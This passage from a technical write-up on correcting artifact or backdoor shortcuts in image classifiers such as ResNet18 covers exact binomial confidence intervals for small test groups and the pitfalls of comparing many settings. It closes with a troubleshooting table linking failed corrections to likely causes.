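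### What small test groups can decide

In the ResNet18 backdoor experiment, artifact-conditional correction classified 32 of 33 images with the box correctly, or 97.0%. The usual approximation for a 95% confidence interval gives 91% to 103%, which is impossible. An exact interval uses the binomial distribution. Its lower end is the accuracy p at which 32 or more correct answers would have a probability of only 2.5%:

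p³³ + 33p³²(1 − p) = 0.025, so p = 84.2%.

The upper end is the accuracy at which 32 or fewer would have that probability:

1 − p³³ = 0.025, so p = 99.9%.

The true accuracy could therefore plausibly be from 84% to almost 100%. Before the correction, the network classified four of the 33 images correctly, which gives an interval of 3% to 28%, so the improvement is far too large to be luck. But the result cannot show that the correction is better or worse than one that gets all 33 right. When two corrections are tested on the same images, only the images that one gets right and the other gets wrong are evidence of which is better. Even if the same correction is right on all of these, there must be at least six for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level, since 2 × (1/2)⁶ is 3.1% and 2 × (1/2)⁵ is 6.3%.

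Showing that accuracy is above 95% takes 72 test images with no errors, or 110 with one error. These calculations account only for chance in which images were drawn, not for differences between pasted and real artifacts or between one trained network and another.

With two validation images in a group, as in most of Delzer and Bender's experiments, the exact interval is 16% to 100% if both are right and 0% to 84% if both are wrong. Two images are enough to detect a complete failure, because a correction with 90% accuracy would get both wrong only 1% of the time. They are much less useful for choosing between reasonable corrections. If one correction has a true accuracy of 80%, another has 60%, and their errors are independent, the better one scores higher 46% of the time, ties 39% of the time, and scores lower 15% of the time.

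Trying many settings makes this worse. If ten settings are each right half of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets both images right is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. It is better to compare a few settings chosen in advance and to enlarge the small groups by inserting the artifact into clean images. The change in each image's logit is more informative than whether its prediction is right, because it shows effects too small to change the prediction.

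### From symptoms to causes

The table lists common test results, their likely causes and what to try next.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Next thing to try |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy collapses | v is not a unit vector, z comes from the wrong layer or class, or v overlaps with valid features | Check the length of v and the source of z. Refit v on matched pairs. With several artifacts, add their directions one at a time to find the harmful one. If the overlap remains, use a conditional correction |
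| Artifact accuracy is unchanged | v misses the artifact's shift, the artifact acts along several directions, the detector does not trigger, or the test images favour the artifact's class | Insert the artifact into images of every class and count the triggers. Compare v with the true shift, then try another layer or more directions |
| One class absorbs the predictions | z is typical of only one class, v carries the difference between classes, or the head gives valid features too little weight | List the predicted classes for each group. Try a reference value between the classes, then refit v. If neither helps, fine-tune the head |
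| The effect differs by architecture | The networks represent the artifact at different layers, or it overlaps with different valid features | Fit v and z and choose the layer separately for each network, then repeat all five tests |
| The correction works on pasted artifacts but not on real ones | v represents traces of the pasting, or the real artifacts vary more | Refit v with real artifacts from the same class, and test by removing artifacts from real images |
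| Artifact relevance falls but artifact accuracy does not rise | The attribution elsewhere has grown, or the artifact now favours another wrong class | Compare the logits of each image with and without the artifact |
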